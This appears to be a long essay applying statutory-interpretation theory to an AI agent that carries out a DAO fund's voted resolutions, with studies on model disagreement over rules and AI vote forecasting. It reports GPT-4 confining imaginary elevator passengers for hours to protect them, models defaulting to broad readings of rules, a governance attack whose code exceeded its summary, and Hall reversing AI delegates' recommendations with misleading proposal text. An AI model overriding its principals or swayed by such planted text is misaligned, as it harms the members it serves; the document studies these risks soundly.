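The 1989 Supreme Court case *Public Citizen v. U.S. Department of Justice* shows what procedure can add. A statute regulated advisory committees "established or utilized" by the president, and the Court had to decide whether it covered the American Bar Association's advice on candidates for judgeships. The president did use that advice in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Court held that the statute did not apply. Textualists accused the Court of cutting "utilized" out of the statute.

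Nourse reached the same result more easily. The House bill had said "establish" and the Senate bill "established or organized". "Utilized" first appeared in the conference committee that reconciled the two, and conference committees may not add new matter. Members who knew this rule would have assumed that the new word changed nothing significant. Conference committees sometimes break the rule, but Nourse replies that members vote on the assumption that the committee has followed it.

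### Forum posts, summaries and code

A DAO usually debates on a web forum, where anyone can post. The agent can start from the tally to find the pivotal members. The January resolution won by 6,000 units, so a supporter with more than 3,000 could have defeated it by changing sides.

Suppose a member with 5,000 units wrote on the forum that she would vote no unless the proposer deleted the words "including tokenized assets" from the draft. The proposer deleted them, and she voted yes. Both McNollgast and Nourse would give this deletion great weight because it came late, concerns exactly this question, and won votes the resolution needed to pass. The agent should therefore leave the token alone.

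Most posts are much weaker evidence. An enthusiastic comment from someone with 12 units shows only one member's view. An opponent's warning that the resolution would let the agent "gamble on tokens" should count for nothing, because otherwise members could widen a resolution by objecting to it. The February messages, which arrived after the vote, are also not evidence of what the members adopted.

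McNollgast's approach works somewhat less well outside Congress. Members of Congress choose a floor manager and can punish one who lies, while in many DAOs anyone backed by enough tokens can make a proposal, sometimes under a false name they can abandon without losing anything. The agent should therefore ask what the proposer stood to lose by lying. A known person with a record of earlier proposals has something to lose, as does a delegate whose supporters can withdraw their votes. The approach also has a drawback that better evidence cannot remove. In a vote weighted by units, a member who can swing the result alone is a large holder, so the people with the most votes also get the most say over what the words mean.

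Nourse's attention to procedure is easier to apply to DAOs. Many DAOs hold an informal poll on a draft before the binding vote. If a DAO's rules allow only corrections of wording between the poll and the vote, the agent should read a change made in that period as a correction, as Nourse reads "utilized".

A proposal that executes itself has two texts, the code and a plain-language summary. Ordinary meaning is the meaning to an ordinary reader, and most holders can read only the summary. A strict textualist might still consider only the code, because that is what the voting software adopts. McNollgast points out that people sign contracts after a superficial look because they can rely on the lawyers who negotiated them. Voters can rely on a summary in the same way if its author would suffer for misdescribing the code. A thief who expects to be gone by then would not suffer. In the 2023 attack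 on Tornado Cash, a service for private payments, a proposal's code did more than its description said.

When the summary and code differ, the agent should treat only what both support as authorized, because everyone who voted yes approved at least that much, whichever text they read. For example, if the summary describes moving $200,000 from the bank into treasury bills, the agent should do so only to the extent that the code also supports it.

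- If the code moves $300,000, the agent should warn the members about the extra $100,000 during the two-day timelock, and cancel the transfer if its mandate allows. If the code has already run, the agent should not base further decisions on the extra amount.
- If the code moves only $100,000, the agent should not move the rest on the strength of the summary.

Sometimes the two texts have no usable instruction in common, for example when they name different assets to buy. The agent then has nothing to carry out and should tell the members so. A standing rule on which text prevails would serve the fund better than any of this reasoning, if the members adopt it before a conflict arises.

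### What the resolution is for

A purposivist asks what problem the members wanted to solve. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who gave the method its classic form, told judges to accept a formally adopted statement of purpose if there is one. If there is none, judges should infer a purpose by assuming that the legislators were reasonable people with reasonable aims. In either case, a judge must not give the words a meaning they cannot bear.

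The January resolution doesn't state a purpose, but the reserve has one, which is to set money aside for bad times. So the most important fact about the token is that the firm has the right to suspend withdrawals. The firm would probably do this in a panic, which is when the fund would need its money.

The method's weak point is choosing how broadly to state the purpose. "Protect the reserve from bank failures", "protect the reserve" and "keep the fund alive" are all plausible, and the last could justify buying almost anything. John Manning has argued that this choice belongs to the legislators. They often compromise on a rule that goes only partway toward a goal, and a judge who pursues the whole goal undoes the compromise. Some January supporters may have accepted "safe" because it was looser than "in treasury bills".

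### Why an agency is a better model than a court

Most of this theory concerns judges, but the agent's work is closer to that of a government agency, such as a regulator that Congress has told to make the roads safer. A judge usually hears about a statute when two sides are already fighting over it and decides whether what someone did was lawful, while an agency has to choose what to do next.

Stack (2015), in *Purposivism in the Executive Branch*, builds a theory on this difference. Textualism can tell an agency which actions a statute permits, but it gives no reason to prefer one permitted action to another. Stack argues that statutes that give agencies power also oblige them to use it for the statute's purposes. An agency must therefore:

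1. work out the purposes of the statute
2. compare the available actions in light of them
3. choose the action that, other things equal, serves them best
4. stay within what the text permits.

A rule about loud television commercials illustrates the method. In 2010 Congress directed the Federal Communications Commission to stop commercials from being louder than the programs around them. Companies that distribute television channels argued that they should be responsible only for commercials they inserted themselves, not those already embedded in a network's programming. For some distributors, more than 95 percent of commercials were embedded. The commission reasoned that Congress wanted viewers to have an even volume, so it held distributors responsible for both kinds.

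Following these steps, the fund's agent compares the deposit, treasury bills and the token against the resolution's purpose, which is to keep the reserve whole and available in bad times. The deposit could lose whatever deposit insurance does not cover, and withdrawing early incurs a penalty. The token adds risks from the firm, its software and its right to suspend withdrawals, in return for a slightly higher yield, which the resolution does not mention. Treasury bills are probably the best choice, and they are safe on nearly any reading. The agent may therefore never have to decide whether the token is a "safe asset", because permission to buy it would not make it the best choice. A judge asked to rule on a purchase of the token would have to decide that question.

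American courts also expect an agency to explain how its choice serves the statute. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the government's decision to drop a requirement that cars have automatic seat belts or airbags, because officials had not considered requiring airbags alone. The fund could similarly require its agent to record the options it compared and the reasons for its choice.

Stack answers several objections to this theory, and some of the answers work less well for the fund.

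Textualists object that a law passed by many people often has no agreed purpose. Stack replies that the US Constitution requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" whenever it delegates power to make law, so these statutes always contain some purpose. He responds similarly to Manning's objection about breadth, arguing that the adopted text contains a principle that both camps have to interpret, however general it is. The fund's members don't have to supply a principle. They happened to do so with the word "safe", but a resolution to "hire a marketing firm" might contain none.

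An agent devoted to one goal may also pursue it further than its principal would like. In an extreme case, he and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to operate an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When two passengers wanted to go out during a deadly epidemic, the model shut them in to protect them and still had not let them out after 16 imaginary hours. Stack accepts that agencies sometimes overreach, but notes that courts can reverse them and that a White House office reviews their major rules. Between votes, nobody can review or reverse what the fund's agent does unless the members appoint someone to do so.

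Stack's argument also relies on advantages that agencies have and an AI agent may lack. Agencies often help draft their statutes, hear constantly from elected officials, and publish proposed rules for comment. The agent could easily publish its proposed readings, but it would hear only from the members who happened to reply, not from the group.

Agency staff also may not see themselves as Stack describes. Of 128 officials in a survey by Christopher Walker, 22 percent called themselves purposivists of some kind and 50 percent textualists. Stack responds that the survey did not define the terms and that his own approach also requires obedience to the text. In any case, his argument is mainly about what agencies ought to do. When he wrote, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. The change affects who has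 the last word on what a statute means, but an agency still has to choose a course of action first.

### Whether AI models read the same rule alike

Members who choose a method of interpretation also need an agent that applies it consistently. He and colleagues measured how much AI models disagree about whether a response complies with a rule, and tried two ways to reduce the disagreement.

They took 56 rules from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude and reworded each as a requirement, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". The cases came from WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They filtered these by language and length to about 166,000, then drew 5,000 at random for testing. Five open models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma, and one of Llama) served as judges. For each conversation, every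 judge marked yes or no for whether the response complied with the rule.

Shannon entropy measured how much the judges disagreed. If a share *p* of the judges says yes, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). For five judges, it is 0 when they all agree, 0.72 when one dissents, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

Without guidance on how to read the rules, the models disagreed a lot. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for a rule about recognizing a right to equality, at least one did in 94 percent. When instructions to read a rule narrowly and broadly led to opposite answers, models without guidance usually gave the broad answer, although for a few rules most gave the narrow one. An agent without instructions on interpretation is therefore already using a method that nobody chose, and its tendency toward broad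 readings makes the worry about overreach more serious.

The first remedy was to add one of twelve reading strategies to the models' instructions: a narrow one modeled on textualism, a broad one modeled on purposivism, or one of the ten canons. The researchers tried each strategy on the five rules with the most disagreement.

| The response must... | Average entropy with no strategy | Lowest with a strategy | Highest with a strategy |
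|---|---|---|---|
| recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad; harmonization) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonization) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies) |
| prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |

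Disagreement fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of rule and strategy and rose in three, by 0.03 at most. But much disagreement remained even under the best strategy, and no strategy was best for every rule. Negative implication, which means treating anything missing from a list as deliberately left out, did best on two of the rules and worst on another.

Strategies can also create disagreement in cases that were clear. For the rule about humanity's benefit, all but one strategy added more disagreement, on average, to conversations where the models had agreed than it removed from those where they had disagreed. Average disagreement across all conversations still fell, because the models had agreed in only 14 percent of them. A fund that wants to prescribe a reading method should therefore test it on its own resolutions, including the easy cases.

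The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. This time a single Qwen model acted as all twelve interpreters by applying each strategy in turn, and the researchers worked on the five rules these interpreters disagreed on most. In one version, a smaller model proposed ten revisions per round, and the researchers kept the one that produced the least disagreement. In the other, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement among the interpreters and for staying close to the original wording. Average entropy for the five rules started between 0.27 and 0.41 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.10 on the 5,000 test conversations with the best revisions that kept the meaning.

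Seven people judged whether the revisions had kept the original meaning. Most of the trained model's revisions passed, but a majority of the judges approved only one of the five produced by prompting alone. The prompted revision of a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity was much easier to apply consistently but useless, because it required every response to contain an original song or rhyme that promotes good behavior.

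Even an approved revision could require less than the original rule. One rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, and its revision only forbade the model to promote or condone it. A response about cooking doesn't oppose torture, but it doesn't promote it either. Nearly every response therefore complied with the revision, which is probably why the interpreters agreed more. The members could make "safe assets" just as clear by changing it to "assets that are legal to own", but that would also require less.

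The study measured agreement among models and had no independent standard for what the rule-makers wanted. If all five models had learned from the same kinds of text that bank deposits are safe, they could approve the deposit in February with an entropy of zero, and the fund could still lose the money. He and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriting does not guarantee the rule-maker's intent, and that they chose the twelve strategies ad hoc. They tested one rule at a time, on chat responses, and did not test decisions about money, rules adopted by vote, or things invented after the rule was written. Their models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over.

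The fund could still use the technique when it drafts its next resolution. Before the April vote, the proposer could ask several models to apply the draft to a bank deposit, a treasury bill and the token, and clarify the wording wherever their answers differ. The members would then vote on the clearer text. After the vote, the agent has no right to change the wording, however much disagreement that would remove.

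## How to decide what the resolution leaves open

Careful reading cannot settle every question. Suppose the fund also has a surplus beyond what it needs for its reserve and bills, and in January the members passed a second resolution requiring the agent to invest that surplus "prudently". The word doesn't settle how much may go into riskier assets, such as company shares, because a prudent investor might hold none or half. Nobody named a figure on the forum, and the obvious purpose, to earn something without losing the money, fits several figures equally well.

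### When the instructions run out

According to Elhauge's *Statutory Default Rules* (2008), the usual answer in American law schools is that an interpreter in this position has to use its own judgment. Elhauge quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks that gaps in the usual sources reveal "the inevitable failure of the agency conception of the judicial role". Sunstein considers this a matter of logic, however wise the judges are. Some scholars welcome the freedom this gives judges and others fear it, but both groups think it is unavoidable. If the fund's agent followed this view, it would invest a thousand people's money according to its own attitude to risk.

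Elhauge thinks the logic is faulty and, like McNollgast, points to contracts. If a contract for goods omits the date of payment, courts make payment due on delivery. They do so because they think most parties would want it, without claiming that these two parties meant it or asking whether it is good for society. In *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules*, Elhauge (2002) argues that an agent that cannot tell what its principal meant can be honest in the same way if it chooses the reading it expects to dissatisfy the principal least. That reading becomes a default rule, which applies until the principal settles the question.

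Sometimes the principal does want the agent's judgment. Congress wrote the antitrust laws in broad terms, and lawyers commonly read this as inviting the courts to work out the details. "Prudently" could be a similar invitation, and if the members wrote on the forum that they would leave the figure to the agent, the agent should pick the figure it thinks best. Without such evidence, it should be slow to assume that the members want its judgment. Elhauge points out that a legislature may leave a gap because it trusts the courts to fill it according to the legislature's preferences rather than the courts' own.

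### What a vote would have adopted

To minimize the group's dissatisfaction, the agent has to know what counts as the group's preference. Elhauge uses the term "enactable preferences" for whatever the lawmaking procedure would have adopted if someone had raised the question. For the fund, that means the limit on riskier assets that a valid vote with the usual turnout would have set.

A poll of members can give a different answer from a vote. Suppose a poll of all 1,000 members finds that 600 want no riskier assets and 400 want a limit of 20 percent. If the 600 own 25,000 units and the 400 own the other 75,000, a vote weighted by units would probably adopt 20 percent. The poll also includes members who never vote. The agent works for the group as its rules define it, so it should try to predict the vote.

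Private aims don't count either, unless they could win. A large holder might like the agent to buy shares in the holder's own company, but the other members would vote that down. Elhauge compares the interpreter to a company officer with a corrupt board, who has no duty to help the board with its corruption. (A holder with most of the units could win such a vote. On Elhauge's view, a group that dislikes the influence its procedure gives to some people should change the procedure, because the interpreter has no authority to correct for it.)

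This approach avoids much of the dispute over whether groups have intentions, because the agent only needs to forecast what a procedure would have produced. Elhauge argues that such forecasts reduce dissatisfaction if they are better than random. The procedure might have produced nothing, because no figure could win. Elhauge sets that possibility aside and asks how likely each answer would be if the group had to give one. If the chance of deadlock were 50 percent and three possible answers had chances of 20, 15 and 15 percent, the agent would assign them 40, 30 and 30 percent instead.

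### Why the least likely answer can be the best

Suppose the agent concludes that the members would have set the limit at 0, 20 or 50 percent of the surplus, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. It might seem that it should choose 0, the most likely answer. Elhauge's rule is instead to choose the limit *x* that minimizes

D(*x*) = Σ *p*(*i*) × |*x* − *i*|

Here *p*(*i*) is the probability that the members would have chosen outcome *i*, and |*x* − *i*| is the distance between that outcome and the agent's choice, *x*. The agent multiplies each distance by the outcome's probability and adds the results.

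| Agent's limit | Distance if members wanted 0 (0.40) | Distance if they wanted 20 (0.25) | Distance if they wanted 50 (0.35) | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 | 20 | 50 | 22.5 |
| 20 percent | 20 | 0 | 30 | **18.5** |
| 50 percent | 50 | 30 | 0 | 27.5 |

The best choice is 20 percent, although it is the answer the members were least likely to give. Moving from 0 to 20 takes the agent 20 points closer to the members' answer with probability 0.60 and 20 points further away with probability 0.40, so the move is worth making. Moving from 20 to 50 takes it 30 points closer with probability 0.35 and 30 points further away with probability 0.65, so the agent should stop at 20.

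Elhauge proves that the middle of any three options on a line is best, however far apart they are, unless one of the extremes has a probability of at least 50 percent. The probabilities measure the agent's uncertainty, not support among the members. A probability of 0.40 for a limit of 0 doesn't mean that 40 percent of the units favor it, since a single committed holder may have more effect on a vote than many indifferent ones.

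The answer depends on how bad each miss would be. If all misses are equally bad, the agent should minimize the chance of missing. That chance is 60 percent for a limit of 0, 75 percent for 20 and 65 percent for 50, so 0 becomes the best choice and 20 the worst. Treating all misses as equal makes sense when a compromise satisfies nobody. For example, if some members can meet only on the 3rd and the rest only on the 17th, a meeting on the 10th is useless. But it is a poor way to set an investment limit, because a member who wanted 0 would presumably mind 20 less than 50.

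That member might still mind excess risk more than a bolder member minds lost income, and Elhauge's proof assumes that a miss is equally bad in either direction. Suppose each point of unwanted risk counts *k* times as much as each point of missed opportunity. A limit of 0 still scores 22.5, because it can only miss by being too cautious. A limit of 20 now scores 8*k* + 10.5, which is worse than 22.5 once *k* exceeds 1.5. So if the members dislike unwanted risk twice as much as unwanted caution, the agent should hold no riskier assets. For money that people would be upset to lose, weighting risk more heavily seems at least as plausible as equal weights. An agent that uses the formula should say which weights it chose.

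Elizabeth Garrett, a scholar of legislation, reviewed the book in *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules* (2009). She was skeptical of much of Elhauge's theory but found this part persuasive as mathematics. She objected that it has "an air of unreality", because courts cannot estimate such probabilities with any precision. She also objected that people disagree about what counts as moderate.

The agent needs only rough probabilities, which weakens the objection about precision. With equal weights, 20 percent is the best of the three limits whenever each extreme has a probability below one half, so the agent doesn't need to know that the probability of 0 is exactly 0.40. Whether an AI system can tell that both extremes are below one half depends on how well it can forecast members' votes.

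If the agent takes "moderate" to mean the middle of the proposals it has heard, a member who wants 50 percent could demand 80 to make 50 look reasonable. The formula is harder to manipulate, because the new demand changes nothing unless the agent thinks the fund might really have adopted it. But some choices have no middle. Treasury bills, bank deposits and business loans don't lie on a line that all members would recognize, so the agent would have to estimate how much the supporters of each option would dislike each of the others. The formula still works with those estimates, but Elhauge's simple rule about the middle option does not.

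### January's voters and today's holders

A change in what the members want is harder to deal with than a change in the facts, such as the bank's losses. Suppose that by March, new owners who like risk hold a third of the units. The agent's principal is still the same fund, but the agent now thinks that January's voters would have set a limit of 20 percent and that today's holders would set 50.

Elhauge argues that January's voters would themselves want the agent to fill gaps in their resolution as today's holders prefer, not as they would have filled them in January. He asks which general rule a group would choose for all its texts, old and new. If courts always follow the enactors, the legislature of 2000 influences how courts read its own statutes in 2100. If courts follow current preferences, it influences how they read every unclear statute in 2000, including those from 1900. Elhauge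 thinks a legislature would rather have influence in 2000, because the voters it represents are alive then and have to live with the results, and because there are far more old statutes than new ones.

A legislature would like it even better if courts followed its preferences on old statutes now and on its own statutes forever. Elhauge replies that if every legislature wrote such a rule, all of them would be worse off, because each would lose the influence it wanted over older laws to its predecessors.

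Part of the argument suits tradable tokens even better than statutes. Someone who sells all their tokens in March isn't affected by what the agent does in June, and would probably have gladly traded influence over June for more influence while they were a member. But a young DAO has few old resolutions, so members gain little from influence over them. Sellers also have some reason to care what the agent does after they leave, because the price they get depends on what buyers expect it to do with the money.

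Elhauge applies the rule only where the text is unclear. If the January resolution had set a limit of 20 percent, the agent would have to keep to it until a vote changed it, whatever today's holders wanted. The current preferences must also be strong enough to win a vote. When rival camps can block each other, the interpreter may not choose between them and should go back to the last preferences that produced a text.

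### Tokens that change hands daily

The most important limit for a fund is Elhauge's rule that courts should follow current preferences only when official action reveals them, meaning later statutes or the decisions of government agencies. Changes in the polls are not enough, because people could not plan around a law whose meaning changed with public opinion. Judges would also make more mistakes and be tempted to present their own preferences as the legislature's.

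For the fund, the clearest official action is a later resolution on a related subject. Suppose that in April the members adopt a 10 percent limit on riskier assets for their scholarship money and don't mention the surplus. That doesn't amend the January resolution, but it is good evidence of how much risk they now consider prudent. A vote can also count if it leaves a known interpretation in place. American courts give little weight to silence alone from Congress, but they presume an interpretation is correct if Congress knew about it and didn't change it when amending the statute. So if the agent publishes its 20 percent limit in March, and in April the members amend the surplus resolution in some other way, the agent has better grounds for keeping the limit. Forum posts, a rise in the token's price, and the known preferences of a new large holder are not official action.

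Without this condition, anyone with enough money could change the agent's instructions without a vote. A trader could buy 20,000 units on Monday, wait for the agent to conclude that the fund's members now want more risk, and sell on Friday. By contrast, a political party that wants courts to read old statutes differently has to win an election first. If the agent waits for official action, the trader has to control the units during a vote, in full view of the other members.

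The fund's agent should accept the stricter condition that Elhauge's book sets for courts, even though the agent resembles a government agency, as Stack's theory suggests, and can read every forum post. Elhauge exempts agencies from the condition and would have them look for any evidence of current preferences, because they know more about politics than courts do and respond to it. But an agency that misjudges Congress can expect hearings and budget cuts, and the fund's agent faces no such check between votes.

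### Bargains that later majorities undo

Even an official vote can harm the people who made the original deal. In 1989 Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out that people who strike a political bargain face two risks. The agent may disobey them, or a later majority may control the agent and use it to undo the bargain. Tying the agent closely to whoever is in power makes it more obedient but the bargain less secure.

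Suppose the cautious members agreed to invest the surplus only because the resolution included the word "prudently". If the agent then reads "prudently" as today's holders would, the cautious members have given up their opposition for a word whose meaning later buyers can change.

Elhauge answers a similar objection, that interest groups will offer less for laws that don't last. He argues that an unclear point was never part of the bargain, and that anyone who cared about it could have insisted on clear words. Likewise, the cautious members could have demanded a number in the resolution. Elhauge thinks gaps mostly concern things nobody foresaw, the legislature chose not to decide, or nobody cared enough about to settle.

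Garrett doubts that ambiguity signals indifference. Some passages are vague because lawmakers wrote them in a hurry, and others because lawmakers cared a great deal and could not agree. In the second case, they expect to keep fighting over the meaning in agencies and courts rather than hand the question to the next Congress. The cautious members may have asked for 10 percent, heard a demand for 40, and accepted "prudently" as the only word that could pass.

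*Congressional Polarization Due to Maximizing Political Satisfaction* (Droske, 2008) examines how reading a law broadly affects the legislators in the middle. The essay starts from a model by Daniel Rodriguez and Barry Weingast, in which seven legislators are ordered from left to right and each votes for a bill if it is closer to their own position than the existing law is. The five on the left support a moderate bill, which is enough to overcome a filibuster, the Senate tactic of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. Suppose everyone expects the courts to read the law more broadly later, which would move it to the third legislator's position. The fifth legislator prefers the existing law to that, so only four supporters remain and the bill fails. Rodriguez and Weingast think this helps explain why Congress has passed so few landmark progressive laws since the 1970s.

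The same thing could happen in the fund even without a filibuster. Suppose the surplus resolution would pass by 16,000 units to 14,000, but supporters holding 3,000 of those 16,000 units would accept a limit of 20 percent and not 50. If they expect the agent to raise the limit as soon as investors who want more risk buy in, they will vote no. The resolution then fails by 13,000 to 17,000 and the surplus stays in cash, which is worse even for the people who wanted 50 percent.

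Droske grants that Elhauge's rule is safer for moderates than theories that let judges follow changing social values, because under Elhauge's rule a statute's meaning changes only when legislators' positions have changed. But the evidence of such a change can be unreliable. Agencies answer mainly to the president and a few committees, and a moderate may vote for a later statute as a package while disliking one provision that would have failed by itself. If the April ballot combines a 40 percent limit for the scholarship money with a popular cut in fees, the agent can't infer that a majority thinks 40 percent is prudent. The agent could meet this objection by counting only resolutions that deal with a single subject, but it would then have less evidence.

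Droske also objects, less convincingly, that the rule offers too little influence over old statutes to be worth having. This objection draws on Elhauge's point that the choice between past and current preferences matters only where new legislation is unlikely or slow, because otherwise the legislature can simply overrule the courts. But as Elhauge notes, following the enactors' preferences has the same limitation, since those preferences will govern in the future only where later legislatures don't bother to overrule them.

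As a repair, Droske also suggests using current preferences only when the enactors' preferences are hard to discover. This would suit the fund. If the record shows that the cautious members traded their votes for a low limit, the agent should honor that bargain until a vote changes it. If the record shows no bargain among January's voters, a later single-subject resolution is the best evidence available.

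The political scientists John Ferejohn and Weingast, as Elhauge recounts, would have an honest agent pick the reading closest to the enactors' wishes among those the current legislature would not overturn. If January's voters wanted a 20 percent limit and today's holders would overturn anything below 30, the agent would choose 30. This makes some sense when an overturned reading cannot be restored. But the fund votes every three months, and its members are entitled to overturn the agent's reading. The agent can keep the limit at 20 and let them raise it in April if they want to.

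### Whether anyone can know what would have passed

Garrett's deepest objection is that enactable preferences may not exist until someone enacts them. Congress rarely votes on a single policy. Leaders combine policies into packages, and whether a policy passes depends on its package. Garrett notes that both main presidential candidates in 2008 had voted against bills funding American troops in Iraq because of what those bills said about a timetable for withdrawal. Two conflicting policies could pass in the same year in different packages, and a popular policy could fail because a single committee blocked it. Estimating a current enactable preference therefore means guessing about a bill nobody wrote, without the actual events that someone reconstructing an old bargain can study.

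A fund's procedure is much simpler, with no committees, second chamber or presidential veto, and a proposal usually goes to a single vote. But the objection still applies, because the result can depend on the order of the votes and on which figure the ballot offers. There is no definite answer to what the members would have adopted until someone specifies the ballot.

Elhauge accepts that results depend heavily on the agenda, and treats this as another source of uncertainty. The agent can consider the ballots someone might plausibly have proposed and assign probabilities to their results. This is reasonable for a question like the investment limit, where most plausible ballots would produce a result near the middle of the members' views. But for a choice with many parts, such as a complete investment policy, the probabilities would mostly reflect the agent's guess about who would have written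 the ballot.

Garrett also rejects the use of agency decisions as evidence of what Congress wants. An agency's leaders usually share the president's aims and go as far toward them as they can without provoking Congress to stop them, so their decisions show what Congress will tolerate. The fund should apply this to its own agent. If the agent has kept 30 percent of the surplus in shares for a year and nobody has called a vote, it has learned only that the members did not object strongly enough to organize one, so it must not treat its own past conduct as official action.

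One objection is that Elhauge's method only moves the interpreter's judgment to a different place. Garrett argues that judges will choose the enactable preference they like when several are plausible. An agent could do the same by making small adjustments to its probabilities. In the example, raising the probability of 0 from 0.40 to 0.51 changes the best limit from 20 percent to 0, and few members would notice. So Sunstein is right that the interpreter still contributes something of its own. But under Elhauge's method, the agent judges how the members would vote, and the next vote may show that it was wrong. A judgment about how much risk is good for them would be much harder to test. The agent should publish its probabilities before the vote so that members can compare them with the result.

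Elhauge also concedes that sometimes nobody can estimate what either the enactors or the current legislature would want, and a default rule meant to provoke a vote would not help. The interpreter then has to choose what seems best, but Elhauge wants that choice to follow established legal principles, so that different judges at least decide alike. For the fund's surplus, the nearest equivalent to those principles is what trustees ordinarily do with other people's money.

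It is also doubtful that real lawmakers would choose Elhauge's rule. Garrett observes that no legislature has told courts to follow current preferences, while about 80 percent of American state legislatures have told them, explicitly or implicitly, to consider the enactors' intent and the legislative history. Elhauge can reply that a legislature acting alone will always favor itself, but that is a reason to think the rule is good for legislatures, not evidence that they want it.

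The fund can avoid this dispute by voting on how the agent should fill gaps. Under a standing rule, the agent could fill them as the adopters would have, unless a later single-subject resolution indicates a different preference. The rule could also set how much weight the agent gives to unwanted risk. It should apply to every resolution, whoever passed it. If January's majority could exempt its own resolutions from later preferences while the agent updated everyone else's, the next majority would have good reason to do the same.

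## Predicting how the members would vote

To fill gaps as the members would have voted, an agent has to predict votes that never took place. The fund's agent could ask one AI model to forecast the result. Or each member could have an AI delegate that has learned the member's views, and the delegates could vote whenever the agent has a question. A ballot of delegates looks more like a vote than a forecast does, because a forecast is only a guess about the group. Whether the ballot counts as a vote depends on the fund's rules.

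### An agent that voted on 3,383 proposals

The largest test of the single-model approach comes from Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*. They gave an agent 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including the lending service Aave and the exchange Uniswap. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each proposal it chose one option from the ballot and wrote a justification, using:

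- the proposal's text and options
- the votes so far, each voter's weight, and how the lead had changed
- the forum discussion, with scores for support and mood
- similar past proposals, and how the token's price and the money held in the service moved after them.

DAO-AI was prompted to choose whatever would maximize the organization's long-term growth, not to forecast the vote, and to treat the running tally as one piece of evidence. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) asks whether AI representatives should be delegates, who follow their constituents' wishes, or trustees, who use their own judgment. Cruger and Burke disagreed over the same question in Bristol. By this distinction DAO-AI was a trustee, but its researchers graded it on how well it matched the voters.

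The agent's choices closely matched the members' votes. It chose the winning option on 92.5 percent of proposals. On average, 91 percent of the voting power and 91 percent of the individual voters made the same choice as the agent. Humans who voted on at least five proposals sided with the winner 76.6 percent of the time on average. Comparing the agent with these voters overstates its advantage at prediction, because a member who votes against a popular proposal is disagreeing with it, not failing to predict the result.

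An agent that sees a nearly complete tally can copy whichever option is leading, so Capponi and colleagues also ran a version without the tallies or the forum discussion. Agreement fell only to 91.7 percent. The agent could apparently predict well from the proposal and its background alone, though a much simpler method might also do well.

### What always predicting "yes" would score

Most DAO proposals pass, and the paper doesn't compare the agent with a rule that always predicts "yes". Its breakdown of the results allows an estimate. Capponi and colleagues sort proposals into "change = yes" and "change = no". If those labels describe how the vote came out, the two-sided ballots compare as follows:

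| Two-sided ballots | Number | Always "yes" | DAO-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2,553 | 100% | 99.1% |
| Rejected | 398 | 0% | 63.7% |
| All | 2,951 | 86.5% | 94.3% |

On this reading the agent has some skill, because it identified nearly two-thirds of the rejections. But most of its agreement needs no AI at all, and the simple rule also beats the average human voter. (The paper is ambiguous about the labels. They may describe what a proposal asked for, in which case the table doesn't give the simple rule's score.)

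Other records suggest that the simple rule would do about as well elsewhere. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* cites acceptance rates of 75 to 90 percent on three early DAO platforms. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports an average approval rate of about 96.8 percent for a family of DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain. Another crude rule is to predict that the option the proposer voted for will win. In the 127,281 proposals that *Voting Biases* examines, the proposer's choice received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. The proposer's own tokens explain about a third of that advantage.

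Close votes are a better test. On 156 proposals the winning option had at most 60 percent of the voting power, and there the agent matched the outcome only 54.2 percent of the time, or 58.1 percent on two-sided ballots. The fund's January resolution, which won exactly 60 percent, would belong to this set. (The recorded winners in the set averaged just 37 percent of the voting power, which is strangely low when three-quarters of the ballots were two-sided. Some outcomes may have depended on a quorum, or the data may contain errors.)

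A high score on past proposals is also weak evidence that a model can predict members' answers to questions that nobody has put to a vote. Members of a DAO often discuss a draft first and drop it if it looks likely to fail, so the ballots mostly contain proposals that someone expected to pass. The agent's questions in February have not been filtered this way. A model that has learned that proposals usually pass might predict "yes" both to moving the deposit into treasury bills and to leaving it in the bank. The agent should therefore ask the model about both options, and distrust it if it predicts "yes" to both. The agent also needs probabilities to minimize the members' expected dissatisfaction, but DAO-AI produces only a choice.

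### How easily the answer changes

The political scientist Andrew Hall describes a smaller test on company votes in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. Many investors follow proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote shares. Hall wrote a prompt containing the principles of ISS, one of the two dominant advisers, and gave it to a Claude model with 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right prompt, the model's answers matched ISS's recommendations on more than 90 percent of them.

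ISS is much easier to predict than a thousand fund members, because it is one firm with stated principles. The sample is also small. If the model agreed on 32 of the 35, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 percent. The rate also changed noticeably with small changes to the prompt, such as emphasizing "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability". Whoever writes the fund's forecasting prompt would therefore have some influence over the forecast of what the members want.

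Hall then tried to mislead the models. His personal delegate, which he had instructed in his own views, had recommended voting against a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks, as he would have. When he added misleading text to the proposal, the delegate recommended voting for it. The imitation of ISS was harder to mislead, but Hall reversed its recommendation on a Disney proposal by reframing the text.

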